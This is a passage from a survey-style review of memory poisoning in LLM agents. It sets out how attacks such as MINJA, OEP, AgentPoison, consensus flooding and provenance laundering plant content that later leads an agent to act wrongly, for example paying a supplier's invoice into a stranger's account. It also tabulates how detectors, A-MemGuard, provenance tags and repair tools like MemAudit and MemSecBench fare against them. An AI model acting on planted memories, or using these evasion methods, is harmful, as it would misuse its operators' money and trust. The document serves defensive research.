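| Incoming text | The raw email, page or tool result, and how it arrived | What the agent will store from it, and which tasks will use it |
| Decision to store | The proposed entry, and its source if the system records one | Entries that arrive later, and the tasks that will retrieve this one |
| Consolidation | Several experiences and the rule the agent draws from them | Experiences outside the window, and tasks unlike those in it |
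| Retrieval and action | The current request, the retrieved entries and the planned action | The evidence behind a rule, if consolidation dropped it |

In the online shop, a filter on incoming mail might catch a supplier's email that tells the agent to remember new bank details, but it would find nothing wrong with the honest message about the cracked mug. A check at retrieval can compare the rule about damaged items with the laptop claim, but the rule no longer includes the fact that it came from one cheap item. According to Lin and colleagues, developers have so far focused on defences at retrieval.

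### Detectors for incoming text

Dash and colleagues tested whether detectors built for prompt injection also catch memory poisoning. They ran four detectors on attacks and harmless items from MPBench, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, while PromptArmor uses a general language model with 70 billion parameters. The table separates attacks with a strong signal, such as a command to remember something, from those with a weak signal, which look like ordinary content.

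| Detector | Attacks caught | Strong signal | Weak signal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
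| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor had the best overall result, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as attacks.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That is true of PromptArmor, which caught slightly fewer attacks and raised more false alarms after adaptation. The conclusion fits CommandSans less well, since it caught more attacks and its false alarms fell from 45% to under 9%. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks after retraining, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold.

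After retraining, all three detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, although PromptArmor's model has about 800 times as many parameters as PIGuard's. This supports Dash and colleagues' view that the weakness is structural. A plausible false statement about a refund policy contains little that a detector of any size could identify as an attack.

### Why most alarms can be false

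A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but planted text is rare in an agent's ordinary reading. Suppose that an agent reads 100,000 items and 100 of them are planted. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the planted items and also flag about 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Roughly one alarm in sixteen would be real. In general, if $p$ is the share of items that are planted, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

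$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.6767}{0.001 \times 0.6767 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 6.3\%.$$

The false-alarm rate itself is uncertain. Dash and colleagues don't state how many items they used for this test, but their PromptArmor percentages fit 300 attacks and 300 harmless items. If so, the 1% rate comes from three false alarms, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The share of alarms that are real would then range from about one in four to one in 44.

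If the system withholds flagged text without review, it loses 1% of its harmless material and lets 32 planted items through. If a person spends two minutes checking each alarm, the review takes about 36 hours and finds 68 planted items.

Screening only what the agent tries to store would make the alarms more useful. If the agent tried to store something from half of the planted items but only 2% of the harmless ones, the detector would screen 50 planted entries and 1,998 harmless ones. At the same rates, it would catch 34 planted entries and raise 20 false alarms, so most alarms would be real. This assumes that the detector works as well on stored entries as on raw text, which may be optimistic because the agent may have reworded a suspicious command into a neutral note.

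### Checking an entry before storage

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against OEP and four other attacks on school mathematics questions. A prompt filter stopped ordinary prompt injection but had little effect on the memory attacks. An LLM auditor examined both user input and memories for harmful content and for factual or logical errors. It cut the ASR to below 15% for the other four attacks, including AgentPoison, but only from 59.14% to 40.29% for OEP.

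The auditor helped against OEP by keeping some harmful rules out of memory. With it, the agent stored the intended rule in 47% of cases, down from 77%. Dividing the ASR by these storage rates gives 76% without the auditor and 85% with it, so the rules that got through did at least as much harm as before. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the auditor rejected useful memories.

Plain false statements can be even harder to catch. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. The attack added 360 false entries to the memory store, three for each of 120 questions about a user. One entry, for example, gave the wrong number of music playlists. The false entries made up 1.2% of the store and reduced the agent's accuracy on LongMemEval from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens each write in four stages but rejected none of them,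 although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

Karunanidhi argues that no filter can generally tell a false statement from a true one without evidence from outside the text. This argument is convincing for a filter that examines each entry alone. A filter that can read the rest of the memory could at least detect that two entries give different numbers of playlists, but it would still need some basis for choosing between them, such as which one came from the user.

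### Narrow write policies

An operator can limit what the agent may store, as Dash and colleagues recommend, instead of looking for bad content. The shop's policy might let the agent store a customer's delivery preferences from that customer's own messages and forbid it to store refund rules or payment details from any email.

The evidence for this is indirect. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with HERMES, but the two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy. A proper test would run the same agent under a broad policy and then a narrow one, using the same attacks, and also measure how much legitimate information each version stored.

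A policy written in the system prompt relies on the model to follow it, but software can enforce a stricter version. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted candidate entries separate from trusted memory. The software around the model controls which entries move across, and the trusted memory that loads automatically accepts only structured entries with little authority. Lin and colleagues describe a similar system, PerMIT, in which values from outside pass through a restricted memory interface and need confirmation for a specific tool. At the shop, a field for date formats might accept only "day first" or "month first", so nobody could use it to store an instruction to copy invoices to a stranger.

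However, these fields can't hold most of what makes an agent's experience useful, such as how to file a claim on a courier's unfamiliar website. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* calls this an intentional trade-off between security and usability. A narrow policy also wouldn't have prevented the shop's bad rule unless it banned all lessons from completed returns, which are the lessons a returns agent most needs.

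### Testing a lesson during consolidation

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies for OEP that act while the agent is forming a rule. In the first, the agent uses external tools to search for a broader range of cases before it generalises. In the second, several independent agents question and debate the lesson before it enters memory. The table shows the ASR for each.

| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
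|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |
| Search for broader cases | 37.43% | 27.43% | 46.49% |
| Debate between agents | 28.86% | 21.43% | 30.70% |

Wang and colleagues tested the auditor only in mathematics, where both remedies worked better, probably because they bring in information the attacker didn't supply. For example, an auditor can confirm that replacing the mug was right, but a search might find a laptop for which a replacement would have been wrong.

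Even with debate, OEP still reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points in mathematics and 16 in medicine. Subtracting these losses from the unattacked agent's scores leaves about 67% and 69%. The same agent with no memory scored 91% and 84%, so an operator who expected this attack would get higher accuracy by switching memory off.

Wang and colleagues do not report any drawbacks of either remedy. Searches and debates need extra model calls for every lesson, and cautious debaters may reject good lessons along with bad ones. Measuring these drawbacks would require running the defended and undefended agents without an attack and comparing their accuracy, time and token use.

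### How A-MemGuard compares memories

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe a defence that acts mainly at retrieval. It relies on the idea that a planted memory may look harmless alone but lead to different reasoning from the genuine memories around it. For each request, A-MemGuard takes the following steps:

1. It retrieves several related memories, four in the main tests.
2. The model reasons about the request separately with each memory, and the system reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of linked ideas, called a path.
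3. The system scores how far each path diverges from the others, and discards the memories behind any that diverge too far.
4. It stores the rejected paths as "lessons" in a separate memory.
5. The agent plans its action using the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

If $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the set of retrieved memories, $\rho_i$ the path from memory $m_i$, $P$ the set of all the paths, $S$ the divergence score and $\tau$ the threshold, then the agent keeps

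$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{kept}} = \{\, m_i \in \mathcal{M}_r : S(\rho_i, P) \le \tau \,\}.$$

Suppose a customer reports a broken laptop hinge. If three of the four retrieved memories support waiting for the return and the fourth supports an immediate replacement, the system discards the fourth. If all four come from cases involving cheap mugs, they all support an immediate replacement, and the system detects nothing unusual. Wei and colleagues explicitly state that the method assumes most of the memory is benign and only a small fraction is malicious.

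### What A-MemGuard's reported results measure

Wei and colleagues report in their abstract that the defence reduces attack success by over 95%. They tested it against AgentPoison on a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, using GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. The next table shows each agent's average over the four combinations of model and retriever.

| Measure | Questions, no defence | Questions, A-MemGuard | Health, no defence | Health, A-MemGuard |
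|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted records retrieved | 28.5% | 6.4% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| Target action | 33.9% | 11.5% | 59.6% | 9.0% |
| End-to-end effect | 41.5% | 29.6% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| Accuracy on normal requests | 61.4% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 62.4% |

The reduction exceeded 95% only in the retrieval result for the health agent. The end-to-end rate fell by 77% for that agent and 29% for the question-answering agent.

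As in the original AgentPoison study, ordinary mistakes may have inflated the end-to-end rates. In three of the four question-answering set-ups, the rate without a defence was within about one percentage point of the agent's error rate on normal requests, and in one of them both were 48.1%. A-MemGuard also raised average accuracy on normal questions, so part of the drop in the end-to-end rate could reflect better answers. The health agent's 100% rate without a defence is far above its normal error rate, so the drop in its rate is better evidence that A-MemGuard works against this attack.

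A-MemGuard cut MINJA's attack success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with the Llama model. These results matter more for most operators because a MINJA attacker doesn't need access to the database.

In every set-up, A-MemGuard had the highest normal accuracy of the four defences Wei and colleagues compared. Compared with no defence, it lowered the health agent's normal accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in one set-up and 9.7 in another, although they describe the loss in usefulness as minimal.

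The comparison worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. On the health agent with the Llama model, raising the number from two to eight cut the end-to-end attack success rate from 42% to 4% and raised normal accuracy from 47% to 66%. Retrieving more helps only while genuine memories outnumber planted ones. If 10% of the memories on a subject are planted and the system picks four at random, the chance that at least two are planted is 5%. If 30% are planted, the chance is 35%. Attackers can also word their records to match likely requests, so that the system retrieves them more often than it would at random.

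*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness and defeats A-MemGuard. The attack floods the store with consistent false entries until they form the consensus. Limiting how many entries one source can add would make flooding harder, but A-MemGuard's comparison doesn't account for sources.

### Five defences against altered histories

Pan and colleagues tested A-MemGuard and four other defences on MemForm, in which an altered history leads the agent to a bad policy. Three of the others screen memories before storage or consolidation. The keyword filter looks for suspicious phrases, memory sanitisation removes or rewrites suspicious text, and the LLM judge decides whether to admit each record. Task Shield acts later and checks whether instructions in memory and the agent's reply serve the user's task.

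The table gives the ASR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column is the share of queries that the agent answered correctly with clean memory and no defence but incorrectly with the defence on.

| Defence | False rule written directly | Fabricated records | Altered scope | Altered selection | Altered order | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 0.0% |
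| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| Memory sanitisation | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| LLM judge | 30.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 1.2% |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 2.4% |

No defence brought the attack success rate (ASR) for altered scope below 63.8%. The keyword filter never intervened, because none of the records contained the phrases it looks for. An operator who sees no false alarms and no detected attacks from such a filter could easily conclude that the memory is clean.

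A-MemGuard helped a lot only when the order of the records was altered. It compares the records with each other when a query arrives, so it matters less which one the agent learned from last. It couldn't help with a false rule written directly into memory, because the rule was a single entry with no others to compare it with.

In the altered-scope test, A-MemGuard quarantined 46% of the records in clean histories but only 18% of those in altered ones. The records in the clean histories conflicted because they supported different actions in different situations, while those in the altered histories looked more consistent. Conflicting memories can therefore be a sign that the agent has learned from a good range of cases.

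These results don't contradict those of Wei and colleagues, who tested a few planted records among many genuine ones. MemForm instead changes the overall balance of the history, which violates A-MemGuard's main assumption. Pan and colleagues also had to adapt A-MemGuard and Task Shield to a memory that stores a short policy instead of separate records. Every defence that uses a language model ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might catch more.

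The pattern was similar with Claude Sonnet 5. Task Shield gave the lowest altered-scope ASR, at 44.0%, compared with 46.9% without a defence. A-MemGuard cut the altered-order ASR from 37.1% to 14.2%, but it raised the ASR for fabricated records from 19.1% to 30.7% and caused new errors on 5.2% of queries. Averaging over all five kinds of alteration makes every defence look slightly helpful or neutral, which hides the attacks that a defence made more successful.

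### Provenance and source isolation

Provenance is a record of where a memory entry came from. It lets the system treat a customer's own words differently from a stranger's web page, even when both look plausible. None of the defences in Pan and colleagues' tests had this information, so they had little chance of recognising fabricated records. Sharma (2026) argues that fluent business prose can get past filters that rely on content, and proposes attaching a cryptographic provenance tag to each entry. Such a tag is hard to alter later, but the cryptography can't ensure that it was correct when attached.

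Tests of provenance have mixed results. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested small models designed to run on local devices. Adding provenance to the memory scores cut the attack success rate from about 80% to zero, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker forged the entries' origin. The planted entries also read like instructions, which the system penalises, so plain false statements might have succeeded more often.

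Karunanidhi's test shows how a provenance score can be too weak or too strong. Aegis ranks entries by similarity to the request and adds a preference for trusted sources. Let $w$ be the weight on similarity and $d$ the number of points an untrusted entry loses. A trusted entry with similarity $s_T$ ranks above an untrusted one with similarity $s_U$ if

$$s_U - s_T < \frac{d}{w}.$$

With Aegis's default settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false entries used wording close to the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked first and the defence had no statistically detectable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245 with a similarity weight of 0.45, which made the right-hand side 0.54. This stopped the false entries, but a legitimate untrusted entry would also need a similarity advantage of more than 0.54 to outrank a trusted one.

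Whether that matters depends on where useful information comes from. When most untrusted entries were harmless and the answers came from trusted sources, the stronger setting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. When the answers depended on evidence from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%. An online shop would have the same problem if its agent needed delivery dates from couriers' emails. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this.

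Consolidating memories makes it harder to track where they came from. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a model's summary of planted content looks like any other summary. It proposes signing each entry's origin and recording which earlier entries the agent derived it from. A cautious system could then give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source. But if an agent merges ten sessions and each has a 20% chance of containing outside text, there is an 89% chance that the summary becomes untrusted. If the agent reads email all day, nearly all of its summaries would become untrusted.

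*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what happens when a summary loses its source. Filtering by source afterwards failed because the source information was gone. Keeping readable source labels in the text wasn't enough, since the agent could still act on the content. Checking whether each action had proper authorisation did stop the attacks, but without reliable provenance it also blocked harmless actions that the user had confirmed. The paper's defence therefore preserves the source through consolidation and checks the authority behind an action just before the agent takes it.

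Attackers can also try to make a source look more trustworthy than it is. Karunanidhi cites a computer-checked proof by Louck that defences based only on content or derivation history can't be sound if an attacker can pass text through a summary or a trusted tool, or fake agreement between sources. According to the proof, the system has to permanently record an entry's origin when it writes the entry. Even then, text from the pre-filled links that Microsoft found would be labelled as coming from a trusted user.

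Metadata can reveal some attacks that individual labels don't. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) uses it to look for coordinated attacks at retrieval. For example, a sudden run of similar entries from a few new accounts would be suspicious even if each entry looked normal. This could help against the kind of flooding that defeats A-MemGuard, but not against a single planted entry, which leaves no such pattern.

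Source isolation goes further than labels by keeping untrusted text out of the context in which the agent decides what to store. For example, one part of the shop's system could read supplier emails and pass only order numbers and dates to the part that writes to memory. Dash and colleagues recommend isolation but didn't test it. It would probably have a similar drawback to Karunanidhi's stronger setting, because the agent can't learn from outside text it never receives.

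Another form of isolation is to give each customer a separate memory, which would block MINJA and OEP. However, the agent could then no longer apply what it learned from one customer's problem to another customer's. A shop could allow some lessons into a shared memory after a further check. Lin and colleagues describe MAPLE-Guard, a system that checks this step because an agent may otherwise gain access to evidence that another agent collected for a different task.

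### Why a trusted source doesn't make a rule transfer

A memory entry's provenance shows where it came from, but not whether its method works on other tasks. The agent wrote the shop's rule about damaged items after handling a real customer's case, and the replacement was right for that case. A signed record could prove both facts, but it wouldn't show whether the rule works for laptops.

In MemForm's order test, the two histories differ only in the order of their records, so a filter that accepts or rejects records by source would have to treat them alike. Yet one history leads to the right policy and the other often doesn't. Such a filter would also reject nothing in MemForm's selection test. Provenance data could help if it also covered how the records were chosen or timed, for example by showing that one outsider controlled when they arrived.

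Trusting the agent's own conclusions could make matters worse. Wang and colleagues argue that agents examine outside text more strictly than lessons they wrote themselves, and that OEP exploits this bias by getting the agent to write the harmful rule. They cite earlier research for the bias and didn't measure it separately. But a system that labels every self-written rule as trusted would have the same bias built in.

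A derivation record can still help an assessor judge whether an experience will transfer to new tasks, because it identifies the original cases. If the record lists ten cases, the assessor can check whether they were different or ten copies of one event.

Evidence that an experience transfers has to come from results on other tasks. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores such results with each experience. A verifier judges the outcome of the agent's work, and the system records the reward, its confidence, how often the agent has used the experience, and links to conflicting experiences. It uses these records to decide which experiences to admit, retrieve, merge or retire.

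MemGuard outperformed ReasoningBank, the strongest baseline tested, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It gained 5.3–7.9 percentage points on web tasks in WebArena and 2.4–3.5 on terminal and software tasks. A version that used the verifier only as a one-time filter gained less, which suggests that storing the verifier's results with the memories helped. These tests measured usefulness and did not include an attacker. An attacker who could mislead the verifier would cause it to give good scores to bad lessons.

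Even genuine scores must be stored with the conditions under which the agent earned them. If the shop's system recorded only the number of successes, the rule would have a perfect score after the mug and the vase. If it also recorded each item's price and whether the item was worth returning, the entry would show that nobody had yet tried the rule on anything like a laptop.

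## Finding and removing poisoned memory

When defences fail, the operator needs the same records of sources and results to repair the damage. Suppose the online shop's agent pays a supplier's invoice into a stranger's bank account. The operator has to find the memory entry that led to the payment, along with any summaries, rules and skills the agent derived from it, and remove or correct them all. The operator then has to check that the agent pays invoices correctly again and still knows what it needs for its other work.

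### Why deleting the original entry may not be enough

Suppose the trouble began with an email giving false bank details for the supplier, and the agent stored three things as a result.

| What the agent stored | Derived from | After the operator deletes the first note |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the supplier has a new account | The email | Gone |
| A weekly summary that mentions the new account | The note | Still there |
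| A skill for paying this supplier, with the account number in it | The summary | Still there |

When the next invoice arrives, the agent retrieves the skill and pays the stranger again. Lin and colleagues add that search indexes can also keep deleted content.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented secret codes and small open models. The agent received a code in a message, the system summarized the message, and the testers then deleted it. One direct question recovered the code in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another. Agents that had never seen the code never produced it. The summaries were word-for-word copies, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary summary would keep a deleted detail. But in another test, memory held only the separate parts of each code and a rule for joining them, and three models rebuilt the code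 in 62–99% of cases. Searching the store for the exact false account number could therefore miss pieces from which an agent can rebuild it.

Skills can also remain after the records they came from are deleted. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that skills derived from poisoned records led to unwanted behaviour in 10 of 25 tasks before those records were deleted and in 8 afterwards, judging by automated scoring with one model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a repair has to follow the links between a source and what came from it, rather than clean one storage location.

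Simple deletion sometimes works. When *MemPoison* deleted the known bad entries from the store and ran retrieval again, more than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean. Deletion is probably most effective early, before the agent has based anything else on the entry.

### Finding the entries responsible: MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful action that someone has noticed. Their system removes one of the retrieved memories, runs the request again and checks whether the harm disappears. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, $y$ the original output, and $y_{-m}$ the output without memory $m$. The influence of the memory is

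$$I(m) = h(y) - h(y_{-m}).$$

If removing the false note makes the shop's agent pay the right account, the note scores 1 − 0 = 1. But if the weekly summary also reaches the model, the agent still pays the wrong account when only one of the two entries is removed, so both score 1 − 1 = 0.

MemAudit therefore adds a second score, $A(m)$, that measures how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It rescales both scores, combines them as $0.6\,I(m) + 0.4\,A(m)$, and removes the highest-ranked memories.

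Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after removal. Random deletion removed as many memories as MemAudit did.

| Agent and model | Share of memory poisoned | Before | Random deletion | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 20% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
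| Questions, DeepSeek | 20% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 15% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 15% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% |

These aren't detection rates, and Tan and colleagues don't report what share of the removed entries were planted or how many harmless ones were also removed. In the shopping test, an attack counts as successful only if the agent buys the attacker's product, so an agent that could no longer shop at all would also score 0%.

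The results depend heavily on two numbers. With GPT-4o on questions, changing the weight on influence from 0.6 to 0.4 left an ASR of 34%, and changing it to 0.8 left 29%. An operator wouldn't know the best weight in advance. The share of poisoned memory matters even more. With 25% of the question-answering memory poisoned instead of 20%, the ASR after the audit was 60% with GPT-4o. In shopping, it was 80–87% once the share reached 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that planted entries then support one another and no longer look unusual. (That comparison also gives DeepSeek's rate at 20% as zero, not the 10% in their main results.)

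MemAudit also assumes that someone noticed the harm, that the operator can replay the event, and that the system either logged the retrieved memories or can repeat the search. The shop would have to replay the payment on a dummy system.

In a less encouraging outside test, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of MemAudit on 150 failures caused by poisoned, outdated, misattributed or badly summarised memories. This version removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even with access to the test's own scoring.

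### Asking the agent to repair itself: MemSecBench

In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues follow the same planted content from storage to harm and repair. The benchmark has 310 cases: 113 in programming and science, 107 in daily life and 90 in office work. Each has three linked stages:

- **Write:** the agent does a task that exposes it to the planted content.
- **Execute:** a later, ordinary task gives the agent an opportunity to retrieve and act on it.
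- **Forget:** the agent receives a general request to check its memory against reliable files, fix only what is confirmed unsafe and keep the rest. The request doesn't identify the bad entry.

The last two stages run only if the write succeeded, and each starts from a separate copy of the same poisoned memory. The tests covered all 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and HERMES), three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5) and four memory systems (the agent's own, Mem0, a version of Mem0 that links entries about the same things, and A-MEM).

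Seven checkpoints track each case. The attack rates below are the percentages of all cases that reached each point in the chain. The repair rates are percentages of only the cases in which the poison was in memory.

| Checkpoint | Average |
|---|---|
| The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% |
| The planted content is in memory | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieves it later | 76.1% |
| The agent's plans or actions follow it | 53.7% |
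| The specified harm occurs | 50.3% |
| Repair: the planted content is gone or no longer in force | 86.3% |
| Repair: every required harmless memory survives | 62.5% |
| Both repair conditions | 56.1% |

A program checks the first point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the others and must cite evidence such as memory snapshots, retrieved text or the records of simulated services. The agent's claim to have deleted something doesn't count as evidence. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of 500 sampled records, so differences of a few points between set-ups mean little.

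Most failed repairs lost useful memory. In about 30% of poisoned cases, the agent removed the poison but lost at least one memory it should have kept. In 6% it kept the useful memories but left the poison, and in 7% it left the poison and also lost useful memory.

The next table averages the three models.

| Agent and memory | Stored | Stored and acted on | Repaired, once stored |
|---|---|---|---|
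| OpenClaw, own memory | 83.1% | 52.5% | 68.0% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 76.6% | 44.1% | 62.1% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 with links | 74.7% | 42.7% | 60.4% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 86.1% | 49.8% | 90.1% |
| HERMES, own memory | 77.8% | 53.1% | 45.2% |
| HERMES, Mem0 | 92.6% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| HERMES, Mem0 with links | 93.7% | 55.0% | 40.8% |
| HERMES, A-MEM | 88.7% | 47.9% | 31.4% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst repair rates of the 24 combinations: 93.3% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and 21.2% on HERMES with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The repair rate also depends on more than the model, since GPT-5.5 averaged 88% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. The software that connects each agent to its memory differed too, so an operator has to test the exact combination in use.

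The storage rate is probably higher than it would be for content planted in strangers' emails, because the content arrived through user messages in 135 cases, and in one published example the task tells the agent to save the relevant passage. The repair rate may not show whether the harm was prevented, because the judge examined only the contents of memory and nobody ran the harmful task again. It also measures how well agents repair their memory without guidance, and an operator who already knew which entry was bad might do better.

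### Repairing what the agent built on a bad entry

In the rollback study, Wang and colleagues gave every repair method a list of the faulty memories in each of their 150 cases. Their own method follows recorded links from those memories to later claims, actions and entries, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes only the affected steps that the final answer depends on. The third column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all cases in which the agent was right both after the repair and when asked afresh.

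| Repair | Right at first | Right both times | Useful memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34.0% | 19.3% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Adapted MemAudit | 32.0% | 22.7% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| Follow links, redo needed steps | 85.3% | 62.7% | 100.0% | 5.7 |
| Let a model decide what to redo | 77.3% | 68.0% | 100.0% | 9.8 |
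| Follow links, redo nearly everything | 84.0% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 24.0 |

Clearing the memory did badly partly because it also removes information the agent needs. Following links gave the best immediate result, but 27% of those repairs failed when the agent faced the request again, including 78% of those for outdated entries. Redoing nearly every step produced the repairs that held up best, but took about four times as many model calls.

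The study provides little evidence about removing derived poison. The method examined 143 derived memories and withdrew none of them. Of these, 141 had other support, and a single unaffected source counted as support even if it backed only part of the content.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested derived material more directly, though with deletions, corrections and changed tools instead of attacks. Its system withdraws everything derived from a bad source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining material, and restores only what passes its checks. Six ordinary memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use. MEMOREPAIR left none when the links between sources and derived items were complete, which its design guarantees. It left 18% with 1% of the links missing and 62% with 5% missing, because one lost link can hide everything further down the chain.

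### Records to keep in advance

An operator can't reconstruct most of these links after an attack, so the agent's software has to record them as it works. It also helps to record each entry's source. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared seven repair procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, on a scale where a perfect repair scores 1 and doing nothing or wiping the store scores 0. Detectors that used only the entries' content scored 0.036. No automatic method could cleanly repair trusted entries that mixed a harmful instruction with a valid fact, so Munirathinam's tool sets them aside for a person to review. Munirathinam developed both the tool and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample.

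| Record | Use in a repair | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memories retrieved for each action | Finding the entries behind a bad outcome | Partly: Tan and colleagues used logs in one test and repeated the search in the other |
| Source of each entry | Removing what one source contributed | Yes, on 30 planted entries |
| Links from derived entries to their sources | Finding summaries, rules and skills to withdraw | Yes for secrets, deletions and corrections, but barely for poisoning |
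| Dated snapshots of memory | Restoring the store from before the attack | Tan and colleagues suggest rollback for heavily poisoned stores but didn't test it |
| A list of memories that must survive | Checking for collateral damage | Chen and colleagues used one for scoring, not to guide repairs |

Restoring a snapshot also discards everything the agent has learned since it was taken. If the false email arrived three weeks ago, the shop would lose three weeks of customers' delivery preferences unless it added them back from trusted records. None of these repairs can undo a payment the agent has already made, so the shop also needs a log of the agent's outside actions.

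### Checking that the repair worked

The operator should repeat the request that failed, try other requests on the same subject, and run ordinary tasks that depend on the memories worth keeping. Saleh and colleagues' never-exposed agents are a useful model for a comparison. The shop could compare its results with those of the same agent running on a snapshot from before the email.

These checks should run on a copy of the memory, because the agent may save the bad content again while answering. With one model, letting the agent store a code it had just recovered raised later recall from 64 of 76 cases to all 76, although two other models showed no consistent increase. The operator should also read whole replies, because a scoring program can miss recovered content. In one test, the program recorded no recoveries for two models, although 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's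 contained the code in a format the program didn't accept.

A few clean results are weak evidence that the poisoned memory is gone. If the agent passes 20 independent checks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and after 100 passes it could still be as high as 3%. The checks are worth repeating after the next consolidation, when a new summary could include an overlooked copy.

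### When the entry is true but too broad

Deleting the shop's rule about damaged items would prevent the laptop mistake, but the agent would also lose the correct guidance that a cheap, cracked mug isn't worth sending back. Limiting the rule to inexpensive items with no resale value would keep the useful part. The operator would also have to make the same change to any skill built from the rule.

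MemSecBench includes a similar problem with time, in which a document gives a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the end date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. Restoring the date would fix the entry if the procedure was genuine. But in this example it came from an attacker, so the operator should first check it with the supplier, and delete it if the supplier doesn't recognise it.

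Some evidence suggests that correcting a memory saves more of the items derived from it than deleting it does. In Zhao and colleagues' tool-use tests, their system restored 45% of the repairable derived items after a correction and 22% after a deletion. On tasks that depended on long histories, the figures were 33% and 5%. However, those tests didn't involve overbroad lessons, and MemSecBench counts corrections and deletions together as repairs. Adding conditions to an overbroad lesson is therefore reasonable but untested, so the operator should test the narrowed rule before the agent uses it again.
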